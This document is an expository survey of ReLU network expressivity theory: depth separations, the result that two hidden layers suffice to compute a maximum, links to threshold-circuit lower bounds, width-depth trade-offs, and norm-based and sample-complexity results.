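The construction starts from a hat in one coordinate, h_0(x) = max(0, 1 − |x_1|), on the cube (−1, 1)^d. A depth-1 network has no hidden layer, so it computes an affine function. The best affine approximation to h_0 is the constant 1/2, with squared error 1/12.

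Each further step adds a hidden layer that makes 2^d small copies of the previous function, one near each corner of a cube with corners at (±1/2, …, ±1/2). Safran moves the corners slightly so that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them. He then centres a cube on each moved corner, small enough that no hyperplane meets more than d of the cubes.

The corners have to be moved because the original ones line up. Half of them lie on the hyperplane x_1 = 1/2, so a few neurons could reach every copy.

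The copying layer computes

S(x) = (x − Δ(x) − τ(x))/r,

where r is half the side of a tiny cube, τ(x) rounds each coordinate to 1/2 or −1/2, and Δ(x) is the displacement of the nearby corner. Suppose x lies in the tiny cube around a moved corner q, which started at s. Then τ(x) = s and Δ(x) = q − s, so S(x) = (x − q)/r. This is the position of x within the tiny cube, enlarged to fill [−1, 1]^d. Applying the previous function to S(x) therefore puts a complete copy of it in every tiny cube.

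Most of the d⁴ neurons compute the displacement. Safran chooses about d³ random subsets of the coordinates and records the parity of the number of negative coordinates in each. Each parity takes a zigzag of 2d neurons. With about d³ parities, the parity vectors of any d + 1 corners are linearly independent, so a suitable small combination of the parities moves all 2^d corners out of alignment at once.

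### Removing one layer at a time

We compare a depth-k network of width w with the function after k − 1 rounds of copying. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along one hyperplane, which meets at most d of the 2^d tiny cubes, so at most wd cubes contain a switch. On each remaining cube, every first-layer neuron is affine, so the first hidden layer merges into the next one. This leaves a depth-(k − 1) network that has to approximate the function from the previous round.

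Repeating the argument inside each untouched cube removes another layer, until an affine function faces the original hat. A share of at least 1 − wd/2^d of the cubes survives each round, so the squared error is at least

(1/12)(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

With the width in the theorem, wd/2^d is at most 1/(2(k − 1)), so the lower bound on the error is at least 1/24. Approximating the copied function by the constant 1/2 gives an error of 1/12, so a depth-k network of at most this width can remove at most half of that error. The bound is tighter for narrower networks. With d = 30, for example, a depth-3 network of width 100,000 removes less than 0.6% of the constant's error.

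Håstad's proof for Boolean circuits also removes one layer at a time, but by fixing random inputs.

### Where the gap begins

For k = 3, the theorem compares depth 4 with depth 3. Taking the unknown constant C as 1 gives these widths:

| Inputs d | Enough at depth 4 (d⁴) | Too few at depth 3 (2^d/(4d)) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160,000 | 13,107 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 390,625 | 335,544 | 0.86 |
| 26 | 456,976 | 645,277 | 1.4 |
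| 30 | 810,000 | 8,947,848 | 11 |
| 40 | 2,560,000 | 6,871,947,673 | 2,684 |

With 20 inputs, the theorem guarantees no advantage, because it rules out only depth-3 networks far narrower than the depth-4 one. The guaranteed advantage begins at d = 26 inputs. With 30 inputs, a depth-3 network must be more than 11 times as wide as the depth-4 network. The real constant multiplying d⁴ is probably larger than 1 for this construction. By the probability estimate in Safran's proof, about 11.5·d⁴ neurons are enough, which moves the start of the guaranteed advantage to d = 31.

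The cubes have sides on the order of 2^(−C′d³) for another constant C′, and each round of copying shrinks them again by the same factor. Safran then stretches the input space until the function's slope is at most 1. The error is constant, but all the data are now at least 2^(c(k−1)d³) from the origin. For d = 20 and k = 3, the exponent is 16,000c, so unless c is very small, the distance is too large for any practical number format to represent.

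Even at k = 2, Safran's theorem is new in allowing weights of any size while keeping the data in a bounded, though very large, region. Eldan and Shamir also allowed any weights, but their data had an infinite tail. Earlier results by Daniely and by Safran and colleagues used bounded regions but limited the weights.

### An exact gap on the ordinary cube

Safran also proves a gap between depths 4 and 3 that involves no exponential scale. The target maps the cube [−1, 1]^d onto the interval from 0 to 1 and has slope at most 2√d. A depth-4 network with hidden layers of at most Cd⁴, 2d and 1 neurons computes it exactly. Any depth-3 network that agrees with it throughout the open cube needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in its first hidden layer, however wide its second hidden layer is. This lower bound is 26,215 neurons for d = 20 and about 17.9 million for d = 30.

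The target is a slightly distorted version of max(0, 1 − |x_1| − … − |x_d|), a pyramid that reaches 1 at the origin. Safran finds 2^(d−1) points on the edge of the pyramid's base where no depth-2 network can match the function, even in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the point. In a suitable plane through such a point, the graph has three creases that meet at the point and stop there. A depth-2 network can't produce this pattern because each neuron switches along a complete straight line, so every crease continues past the point.

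If a depth-3 network computes the pyramid exactly, each of these points must lie on a hyperplane where some first-layer neuron switches. Otherwise, the first hidden layer would be affine near the point and could be merged with the next, leaving a depth-2 network that matches the function there, which is impossible. The distortion moves the points so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, which gives the lower bound.

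This argument applies only to exact representation. A depth-3 network could miss all 2^(d−1) points by a tiny amount and still be an excellent approximation. Requiring exactness also makes the proof much simpler than those for average error. The same is true for the maximum function, where an elementary geometric argument gives an exact lower bound.

### Products of square roots

In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026), Krishnan and Mossel obtained a trade-off between depth and width for exact computation on bits. They considered the function that takes n bits, selects the i-th prime whenever the i-th bit is 1, and outputs the square root of the product of the selected primes. For n = 3, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the input 101 selects 2 and 5 and gives √10.

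A network of depth n + 1 computes this function by updating a running product a, one bit at a time:

ReLU(a − Mx_i) + ReLU(a√p_i − M(1 − x_i)).

Here p_i is the i-th prime and M is a number larger than any product that occurs. If x_i = 0, the second term vanishes and a stays the same. If x_i = 1, the first term vanishes and a is multiplied by √p_i. This takes two neurons per bit if each bit goes directly to the layer that uses it. In a strictly layered network, each layer would need up to n more neurons to pass on the bits that later layers use.

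Any network of depth r and width w that computes the function exactly must satisfy w^r ≥ c·2^n for some constant c. The weights along each path from an input or bias to the output multiply to give one number. For a given input, the network's output is the sum of these numbers over the paths that start at a value of 1 and pass only through active neurons. There are on the order of w^r paths, so all 2^n possible outputs are sums of numbers from one list of that length. But the 2^n square roots are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless every coefficient is zero, so a list of fewer than 2^n numbers could not produce them all.

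Ignoring the constant, 100 bits require a width of about a million at depth 5, 1,024 at depth 10 and 32 at depth 20. This is the same pattern as for the sawtooth, with paths in place of linear pieces, so this function gives no exponential gap between two fixed depths either. At depth n, one layer fewer than in their construction, the trade-off requires only a constant width.

Krishnan and Mossel stress that their lower bound also depends on infinite precision. If the output is needed only to a number of digits polynomial in n, a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute it by adding logarithms and then exponentiating.

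### What a well-behaved gap would imply

A threshold circuit works on bits, and each of its gates outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove depth separations for these circuits. Hajnal and colleagues proved one between depths 2 and 3, but only if the depth-2 circuit's weights are at most polynomially large. The problem was still open for depth 2 with arbitrary weights, and for all greater depths, when Vardi and Shamir connected it to ReLU networks.

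Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Nearly all the inputs lie in a box whose side is polynomial in d.
- Given the other coordinates, no coordinate usually concentrates in an extremely narrow range.
- The target's values are at most polynomially large, apart from rare exceptions.

Gaussian data meet these conditions if their variance isn't too small in any direction, and so does the uniform distribution on a ball. Now suppose that a ReLU network of some fixed depth k′ and polynomial width can approximate the target, but no such network of depth k can, where k is at least 4 and less than k′. Then some Boolean function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3k′ + 1 but none of depth k − 2. A ReLU separation would therefore settle one of the following questions:

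| Depth k of the shallower ReLU network | Threshold circuits that the result would separate from some larger fixed depth |
|---|---|
| 4 | Depth 2, with arbitrary weights |
| 5 | Depth 3 |
| 6 or more | Depth k − 2, which is at least 4 |

To prove this, Vardi and Shamir convert the deep ReLU network into one made almost entirely of threshold gates. They first round each input to a point on a fine grid. Rounding can change the output a lot only where the network is very steep, and few inputs fall near those places. This is because, along any one coordinate, the network has only polynomially many linear pieces and its output is bounded, so the very steep pieces must be short. They can then also round the weights to polynomially many binary digits.

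Once all the numbers are strings of bits, threshold gates can do the arithmetic. The converted network has depth 3k′ + 3, and the layers between its first and last form a threshold circuit of depth 3k′ + 1. No circuit of depth k − 2 can compute the same function, because substituting it for these layers would give a ReLU network of depth k that approximates the target, and we assumed that no such network exists.

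The circuit problem in the last row of the table has a further obstacle. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that most known methods for proving circuit lower bounds would also give an efficient test to tell random functions from non-random ones. Polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that cryptographers believe no efficient test can tell from random. If that belief is right, those methods can't prove that any function is too hard for such circuits.

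Krishnan and Mossel prove a related result for networks with yes-or-no outputs. For any integer z, the difference ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs can replace a threshold gate. A function that is too hard for ReLU networks of a given depth is therefore too hard for threshold circuits of about half that depth. This consequence does not apply to their own separation, because its outputs are exact real numbers.

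The theorem of Vardi and Shamir does not apply to Safran's hierarchy because the hierarchy's data lie exponentially far from the origin. For large d, a box of polynomial size around the origin contains none of the data, which violates the first of the theorem's three assumptions. The other two hold. Shrinking the data into the unit cube would satisfy the first assumption but violate the second, since all the data would then lie in exponentially small cubes. The hierarchy therefore has no known consequences for threshold circuits. Bringing the data within polynomial distance of the origin while keeping the other properties would solve the circuit problems in the table.

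### Progress since August 2026

The threshold-circuit questions were still open in November 2026. Earlier that year, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, improved the best lower bound for depth 2 with arbitrary weights for the first time in a decade. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) gives that bound as about n^2.5 for n input bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For depth 3, the best known bound is about n^1.5 gates, even when all weights are polynomially large. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR*, counts connections instead of gates and proves a bound of nearly n³ at depth 2. All of these bounds are polynomial, but even the weakest separation in the table would require one that exceeds every polynomial, so no one had yet proved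 a well-behaved ReLU separation with k ≥ 4.

Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not cover a gap between depths 3 and 4, and Safran knows of no major circuit result that such a gap would imply. He proposes this gap as the natural next problem, with data at polynomial distance and error averaged over the data. The Gaussian result of Bortolotto and colleagues came two months later, but it concerns only depths 2 and 3 and still limits the weights.

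## Can enough width replace depth, or enough depth replace width?

Width and depth can each replace the other. Mathematicians proved only in October 2026 that two hidden layers of unlimited width can exactly compute every function that any ReLU network computes. The width may have to be exponential. Conversely, a network only slightly wider than its number of inputs can imitate any wide network with a modest increase in parameters, but it needs many more layers.

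By the universal approximation theorem, one hidden layer is enough for approximation if it is wide enough. Width and depth are harder to exchange when the network must match its target exactly. ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function and no others, so the question is how many hidden layers they need to represent them all.

### Creases that stop

A single hidden layer can represent every piecewise-linear function of one input, but with two inputs it cannot represent max(0, x, y). Peyré (2026), in *Convex neural networks*, points out that the three creases in this function's graph are half-lines. They leave the origin in the directions (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1) and do not continue on the other side.

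A neuron in a single hidden layer switches along a complete straight line. Wherever we cross that line, the same neurons switch, so the network's slope changes by the same amount. Several neurons can share a line and cancel each other, but then they cancel along all of it. With max(0, x, y), crossing the line x = 0 changes the output from 0 to x where y is negative, but the output is y on both sides where y is positive. A single hidden layer can't produce this, no matter how many neurons it has.

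Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu published the result in 2017. Their proof omitted the case in which neurons sharing a line can cancel. Safran (2026) closed this gap in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*.

Two hidden layers need only four neurons:

max(0, x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)).

The sum inside the outer ReLU equals max(x, y). The outer neuron switches where this maximum is 0, along a line that bends at the origin. It outputs 0 wherever x and y are both negative, which removes the unwanted half of the crease along x = y.

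### A tournament

The same trick gives the larger of any two numbers with three neurons, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b − a). To find the largest of d numbers, a network can compare them in pairs, keep the larger number from each pair, and repeat until one is left. This takes log₂ d hidden layers, rounded up. For ten numbers, the network has four hidden layers and 31 neurons, including two neurons each time it passes an unpaired number to the next layer.

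Arora and colleagues used the tournament to show that every piecewise-linear function of d inputs has a network with at most log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. They relied on Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun's 2005 theorem that any such function is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 affine functions. With one input, each term is plus or minus the maximum of two affine functions and has a single bend. A network can run one tournament per term in parallel and add the results. Seven hidden layers are therefore enough for any such function of 100 inputs, although the theorem does not limit the number of terms.

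The depth needed for the maximum of d + 1 numbers therefore settles the depth needed for every piecewise-linear function of d inputs.

### The conjecture and its refutation

In 2021 Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu and colleagues conjectured that no network, however wide, can compute a maximum with fewer hidden layers than the tournament uses. The smallest unsettled case was the maximum of five numbers, for which the tournament uses three hidden layers.

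Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, refuted the conjecture with a formula that takes only two:

max(x_1, …, x_5) = ½ (P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4 + Q − R_13 − R_14 − R_23 − R_24).

Each term is the larger of two quantities that themselves need only one layer of pairwise maxima. Write S for x_1 + x_2 and T for x_3 + x_4. Then, for example,

- P_1 is the larger of max(2x_5, S) and max(x_1, x_3) + max(x_1, x_4)
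- Q is the larger of 2x_5 and max(S, T)
- R_13 is the larger of max(2x_5, x_1 + x_3) and max(S, T).

The other terms have the same form with the first four inputs exchanged. For the inputs 3, 1, 2, 0 and 0, the four P terms are 6, 4, 5 and 4, Q is 4, and the R terms are 5, 4, 4 and 4. The P terms and Q sum to 23 and the R terms sum to 17, so half the difference is 3, the largest input. Unlike a tournament, which only compares inputs with each other, this formula compares sums of inputs and then subtracts the terms that make unwanted comparisons.

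Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, searched for longer formulas by computer. Each building block is the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima. Because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, they averaged each block over all orderings, so they only had to check inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs, a pairwise maximum is the later of the two inputs, and the target, the overall maximum, is the last input. The search then becomes a finite system of linear equations, which they solved in exact fractions for up to twelve numbers.

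Their first layer computes only pairwise maxima, so the formula can be nested. If a group of g numbers replaces each of the twelve inputs, every pairwise maximum becomes a maximum of 2g numbers, which a shallower network can supply. Each further layer therefore multiplies the count by six. These are the most numbers each method can handle:

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
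|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

The first version of the paper by Rueß and colleagues covered only up to ten numbers, and in August 2026 Safran still listed the case of eleven as open. The second version, dated September 1, extended the result to twelve numbers, which also covers every piecewise-linear function of up to eleven inputs. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough, but thought a proof was probably beyond current techniques.

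### Two hidden layers are always enough

The next month, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers can represent every piecewise-linear function of any number of inputs. One hidden layer is not enough, by the argument about creases.

The proof translates functions into shapes. Each convex shape corresponds to a function that takes weights x and returns the largest weighted sum ⟨p, x⟩ over all points p in the shape. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex with n corners, which is a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other, and taking the maximum of two functions corresponds to taking the convex hull of both shapes. One hidden layer produces sums of line segments, such as parallelograms and slanted boxes, and differences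 between these sums. A second layer can join a slanted box to a point, which gives a pyramid.

The task is then to build a simplex by adding and subtracting pyramids. Cutting a shape into pieces adds no depth, because the function of the whole is the sum of the functions of the pieces, corrected for their overlaps. Flat leftovers add no depth either, because they correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which the network can already compute by induction.

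Brunck and colleagues give two proofs. In the more concrete one, they enlarge the simplex by a factor of n and cut it with n planes through its centre. For three numbers, this divides a triangle of side 3 into three triangles of side 1 and three parallelograms. The parallelograms are sums of segments and need only one hidden layer, so three copies of the original triangle remain. In general, discarding everything that reduces to lower dimensions leaves n copies of the simplex. They then use a counting argument to rewrite the same collection of pieces, with suitable weights, as a signed sum of pyramids. Dividing by n! gives the simplex.

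The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the constructions behind the main lemmas of this proof and then wrote a version for the proof assistant Lean. Two other groups reached the theorem at about the same time.

### How wide the shallow network has to be

The sum in the concrete proof runs over n!·2^(n−2) pyramids, not counting the leftovers. That comes to 960 pyramids for five numbers and about 929 million for ten.

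*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a construction without induction and an explicit upper bound on its size. The first hidden layer has about n²/2 neurons, and the second has at most 2^(O(n log n)). For ten numbers, the formula allows 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, compared with 31 in the whole tournament.

Far smaller networks may exist. For six numbers, the same formula gives widths of 22 and 315,872, but the network in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) has widths of only 17 and 41. Zimmermann knows of no lower bound on the second layer's width that grows with n. Nobody knows yet whether two-hidden-layer networks of size polynomial in n can compute the maximum of n numbers.

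The best general lower bounds are polynomial. Safran proves in his paper on the maximum that a depth-3 network for the maximum of d numbers needs a width of about d²/8. For larger depths k, up to log₂(log₂ d), the width must be at least

0.1 · d^(1 + 1/(2^(k−2) − 1)).

For 65,536 numbers, this requires about 537 million neurons at depth 3 but only about 264,000 at depth 4. The tournament has depth 17 and width 98,304.

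Like the proof of his exponential hierarchy, this one removes one layer at a time. Each pair of inputs has its own crease, where one overtakes the other as the largest. If the first layer is too narrow to produce most of these creases, Turán's theorem from graph theory guarantees a group of inputs for which it produces none of the pairwise creases. Safran sets the other inputs to extremely negative values, chosen so that no first-layer neuron switches on or off while the inputs in the group vary between 0 and 1. The first layer then merges into the next, and the resulting shallower network has to compute the maximum of the group. After enough rounds, a network with a single hidden layer would have to compute the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

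For other functions, such as Safran's distorted pyramid, networks with two hidden layers definitely need exponential width. Before October 2026, nobody knew that a network with two hidden layers could match the pyramid at all.

### Weights that are whole numbers

Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved in 2023 that the conjecture of Hertrich and colleagues is true if every weight has to be a whole number. With such weights, K hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers if and only if n is at most 2^K, so the tournament uses as few layers as possible.

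The reason is a parity argument, which Myrisiotis (2026) illustrates with max(0, x, y) in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*. The function has three creases starting at the origin, and the first points after the origin with whole-number coordinates on them are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). The function equals 0, 0 and 1 at these points, and the sum of these values, with sharper creases given proportionally more weight, is 1.

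For ReLU(x) + ReLU(y), the creases are the two axes and the total is 2. The total is even for any network with one hidden layer, whole-number weights and no biases, because a neuron contributes nothing along its own crease, where its output is 0, and any two neurons contribute equal amounts along each other's creases. In four dimensions, a similar total is even for networks with two hidden layers under the same restrictions, but it is 1 for the maximum of five numbers, so these networks can't compute that maximum.

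The argument fails when weights can be fractions. The formula of Bakaev and colleagues has a factor of ½ in front. Without it, the weights would be whole numbers and the network would compute twice the maximum. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, shows that a network with whole-number weights can also compute twice the maximum of six numbers. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple of the maximum that such a network can compute is either 2 or 6.

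The denominators of the weights also matter. Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Maximilian Merkert proved that if a prime p divides none of them, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least log_p n hidden layers, rounded up. The denominators of finite decimals have no prime factors other than 2 and 5, so the bound holds with p = 3, and two hidden layers with decimal weights can compute the maximum of at most nine numbers. For a network with two hidden layers to compute the maximum of 100 numbers, each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 must divide the denominator of at least one weight.

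Depth also has a lower bound if the network may bend only where the maximum itself does. Brunck and colleagues cite a result by Moritz Grillo, Hertrich and Loho that such networks need at least on the order of log log n layers to compute the maximum of n numbers.

### Networks that cannot subtract

The two-layer formulas depend on subtraction. An input-convex network can't subtract the outputs of its hidden neurons, because the weights on those outputs can't be negative. This restriction guarantees that the network's output is a convex function. Every layer can also take the inputs directly, with weights of either sign. Researchers use these networks to learn the convex functions that describe the optimal way to move one probability distribution onto another.

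For input-convex networks, width can't replace depth even when the network only has to approximate the function. Peyré proves that any such network with one hidden layer, however wide, has a maximum error of at least 1/12 on max(0, x, y) over the square [−1, 1]².

His proof uses seven points: the corners (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1) of a triangle, its centre, and the midpoints of its sides. For any function, the proof adds the values at the corners to three times the value at the centre, then subtracts twice the values at the midpoints. This total is 0 for an affine function and never negative for a ReLU neuron, so it is never negative for a sum of neurons with nonnegative weights. For the target, it is 1 + 0 − 2(0 + ½ + ½) = −1. The absolute values of the seven coefficients add up to 12, so changing the target by less than 1/12 at each point would leave the total negative. Any sum of neurons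 with nonnegative weights must therefore differ from the target by at least 1/12 at one or more of the seven points.

Two hidden layers compute max(0, x, y) exactly, but they can't approximate max(0, x, y, −x − y − ½) to arbitrary accuracy. Peyré shows that every fixed depth fails in this way on some convex function of two inputs. With one input, a single hidden layer is enough.

Depth that grows with the required accuracy solves the problem. Any continuous convex function on the square is close to a maximum of affine functions, and a network can find this maximum by keeping a running record g and comparing it with one affine function ℓ at a time:

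max(g, ℓ) = ReLU(g − ℓ) + ℓ.

For m affine functions, this takes m − 1 hidden layers with one neuron each.

### The narrowest useful network

An ordinary network, which receives the inputs only at its first layer, can also compute the running maximum. On the unit cube the inputs are never negative, so d neurons per layer can carry them forward unchanged while one more does the comparison, for a total width of d + 1. According to Arora and colleagues, Boris Hanin proved in 2017 that this width is enough for every positive convex piecewise-linear function on the cube, and that d + 3 is enough without convexity.

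A network of width d is too narrow in general. For example, with one input and one neuron per layer, each layer applies a monotone function, so the whole network is monotone. It can't approximate even the hat function, which rises and then falls, although two neurons in a single layer compute it exactly.

Zhou Lu and colleagues proved in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks: A View from the Width* (2017) that ReLU networks of width d + 4 can, with enough depth, approximate any integrable function of d inputs in L1 error, while networks of width d fail for almost all of these functions at any depth. Hanin and Mark Sellke showed that the minimum width is exactly d + 1 for approximating continuous functions with one output on a bounded region, measured by maximum error.

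These results show that narrow networks can approximate everything, but not how deep they have to be. Lu and colleagues found wide networks that narrow networks can match only if the narrow networks' depth grows polynomially. They left open whether matching some wide networks requires an exponential increase in depth, as matching some deep networks with shallow ones requires an exponential increase in width.

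### One neuron at a time

Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir showed in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) that enough depth can replace width. A network whose width is on the order of the input dimension d can approximate any target ReLU network, however wide, and its number of parameters is larger by roughly a linear factor at most. They also reduced the width to d + 2, which adds a further polynomial factor to the number of parameters.

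The basic idea is easiest to see for a target with one hidden layer of n neurons, which computes

f(x) = c + a_1 ReLU(⟨w_1, x⟩ + b_1) + … + a_n ReLU(⟨w_n, x⟩ + b_n).

The narrow network computes one of these terms per layer. In each layer, d neurons carry the inputs forward, one computes the next ReLU, and one holds the sum of the terms so far. Adding a large enough constant to this sum keeps it positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The output step subtracts the constant, and the result is exact on the unit cube.

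With ten inputs and 1,000 neurons, the wide network has about 12,000 parameters. The narrow one has 1,000 layers of 12 neurons and about 23,000 nonzero parameters. The number of parameters less than doubles, but the number of neurons rises twelvefold because most neurons in the narrow network only copy the inputs. The narrow network also takes longer to compute because its 1,000 layers must be evaluated in order, while a wide layer can evaluate all its neurons at once.

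A target with several hidden layers is harder to imitate, because each second-layer neuron takes the whole first layer's outputs as input. A narrow network has too few neurons to hold these outputs separately, and recomputing them for each neuron would multiply the computation at each layer. Instead, the network can round the outputs, pack them into the digits of a single number, as in the digit method for storing functions, and unpack them when needed. The rounding makes the result approximate. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the target times the number of digits.

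Depth can also replace width in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of a signal. In *From MLP universality to ConvNet Universality*, Peyré (2026) replaces a wide hidden layer with a deep network that has a constant number of channels.

Making a network narrow therefore multiplies its parameters by a modest factor and lengthens the computation, while making it shallow can increase its size exponentially. A network of width 3 can compute any function of one input that a single layer of 1,048,576 neurons computes on [0, 1], and it needs about 3.1 million neurons, three times as many. But the sawtooth that a deep network computes with 40 neurons needs 1,048,576 in a single layer, and by Telgarsky's theorem even a good approximation at small depth takes exponentially many neurons.

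## Does the saving remain when weight size and numerical precision are counted?

For the sawtooth h_m, the saving remains if we count the bits needed to store the network. It disappears if we use a norm that multiplies the sizes of the weights across layers, because that norm is exponentially large at every depth. For functions of many inputs, a second hidden layer can still give an exponential saving. On a computer, numerical precision also limits how many hats can be composed, because each one uses up one binary digit of the input.

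### Why the size of the weights matters

The number of neurons roughly indicates how much memory and computation a network needs, but it is a poor guide to how well the network generalises, because modern networks often have more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels. Peter Bartlett argued in 1996 that the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than the size of the network. If the weights are small enough, even a very wide network cannot fit random labels, so a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern.

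Training often keeps weights small through weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Theorists therefore also study networks with unlimited width but a limit on the total size of the weights. The results depend heavily on how they measure that total.

### Multiplying weights along paths

Nakhleh and Nowak's *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* uses the path norm, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output, through one neuron per hidden layer, and adds up the products. In the first layer, the larger of a neuron's weight and bias counts as its weight. Later biases count as weights on a constant 1. A function's norm at a given depth is the smallest path norm that lets networks of that depth and any width represent the function or approximate it as closely as desired.

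The hat 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) has two paths, with products 2 and 4, so its path norm is 6. In the composed network, every path that reaches a hat continues through a weight of 2 or −4, so each hat multiplies the total by 6. The sawtooth network therefore has a path norm of 6^m, plus less than 7% for the biases.

Nakhleh and Nowak prove that depth can't greatly reduce the norm needed to compute the same sawtooth, whichever network is used. For any function of one input on [−1, 1], the norm needed at any depth is at least half the norm needed at depth 2. They call this depth saturation.

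Their proof tracks a quantity I(f), the total of all the slope changes of f plus one term for each end of the interval. Each end term is at least as large as the slope at that end. I(f) is never smaller than the depth-2 norm. For an affine function wx + b with w and b between −1 and 1, I(f) is at most 2. A weighted sum of functions within this limit also stays within it if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

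Applying a ReLU can't raise I(f) either. Suppose f dips below zero, going down with slope −s and coming back up with slope t. Its slope must change by at least s + t in between. The ReLU replaces the dip with a flat stretch, so the slope changes from −s to 0 and then from 0 to t, a total of exactly s + t. If f is still negative at the end of the interval, the end term covers the new bend. So for every function f with norm 1, at any depth, both I(f) and the depth-2 norm are at most 2.

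The slope of h_m changes by 2^(m+1) at each of its 2^m − 1 bends. Its depth-2 norm is at least the total of these changes, so its norm at any depth is at least half of that total:

(2^m − 1) × 2^m.

For m = 20, this is about 1.1 trillion. The network with one hidden layer has a path norm of about 2.2 trillion, while the deep 40-neuron network has a path norm of about 3.9 quadrillion, more than 1,700 times as large.

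### Amplification at every layer

Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that the sawtooth needs amplification, not just repeated application of a nonlinear function, to gain teeth. The hat must shrink to a sixth of its height to have a norm of 1. Its outputs then never exceed 1/6, so they fall on the rising side of the next hat, which divides them by 3. After 20 applications, the function still has only one tooth, about 1.4 × 10^−10 high. The half-height hat described earlier fails to add teeth for the same reason.

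But neither a neuron count nor a limit on individual weights rules out amplification. If we replace the neuron with output weight 2 by two copies with weight 1, and the neuron with weight −4 by four copies with weight −1, every weight in the sawtooth network becomes 1 or −1. For m = 20, the network then has 120 neurons instead of 40 and amplifies just as much.

Weight decay barely penalizes amplification either. Without biases, doubling every weight in a network of depth L multiplies its output by 2^L but the sum of squared weights only by 4. For the deep sawtooth network, this sum grows linearly in m, as 40.25m − 18. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron with input weight w and output weight a changes the slope by |aw| and adds at least 2|aw| to the sum, so the sum must be at least twice the total slope change.

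| m | Path norm, deep network | Path norm, one hidden layer | Sum of squares, deep network | Sum of squares, one hidden layer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,294 | 2,016 | 183 | 3,968 |
| 10 | 64 million | 2.1 million | 385 | 4.2 million |
| 20 | 3.9 quadrillion | 2.2 trillion | 787 | 4.4 trillion |

The path norm gives a learning guarantee that hardly depends on depth. Nakhleh and Nowak show that the ability of ReLU networks with path norm 1 and d inputs to fit random labels on N examples falls at least as fast as √((L + log d)/N), whatever their width. This bound scales with the norm, so for h_20 it becomes useful only with about 10^24 examples. Telgarsky's warning about estimates based on the Lipschitz constant applies here too.

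With several inputs, the theorem limits how much a function's slope can change along any straight line through the origin. On the unit ball, a function with norm 1 has a total slope change of at most 2 along such a line, at any depth. A wave cos(πnx) in one direction therefore has a norm of at least 2πn². This grows only with the square of the frequency n, so moderately fast waves don't require a very large norm.

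A second hidden layer also adds functions that one hidden layer can't produce at any finite norm, such as the pyramid max(0, a − |x_1| − … − |x_d|) in two or more dimensions, with a suitable a. Nobody knows whether a third hidden layer adds more such functions. For networks with one input, Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that nothing changes after the second layer.

### Learning from fewer examples

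*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) shows that depth can also reduce the number of examples needed for learning. The inputs are pairs of random unit vectors x and x′ in d dimensions, and the target applies a sawtooth with 3d cycles to √d⟨x, x′⟩. The learner is given noiseless examples and chooses a network of unlimited width by trading off training error against the sum of squared weights.

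With two hidden layers, on the order of d^15/ε² examples are enough to reduce the squared error to ε with high probability. With one hidden layer, the expected squared error is at least 0.0001 if there are fewer than 2^(cd) examples, where c is a positive constant. This holds even if someone who knows the true error picks the best trade-off.

The lower bound relies on the fact that a depth-2 network needs exponentially large weights to approximate the target. Parkinson and colleagues derive this from the earlier theorems about width, because randomly sampling neurons from a wide depth-2 network with small weights gives a narrow network that approximates the wide one. But some depth-2 network fits the training examples exactly with a sum of squared weights that grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. A learning rule that favors small weights won't choose a network with a larger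 sum than this. Unless there are exponentially many examples, the network it chooses therefore has weights too small to approximate the target.

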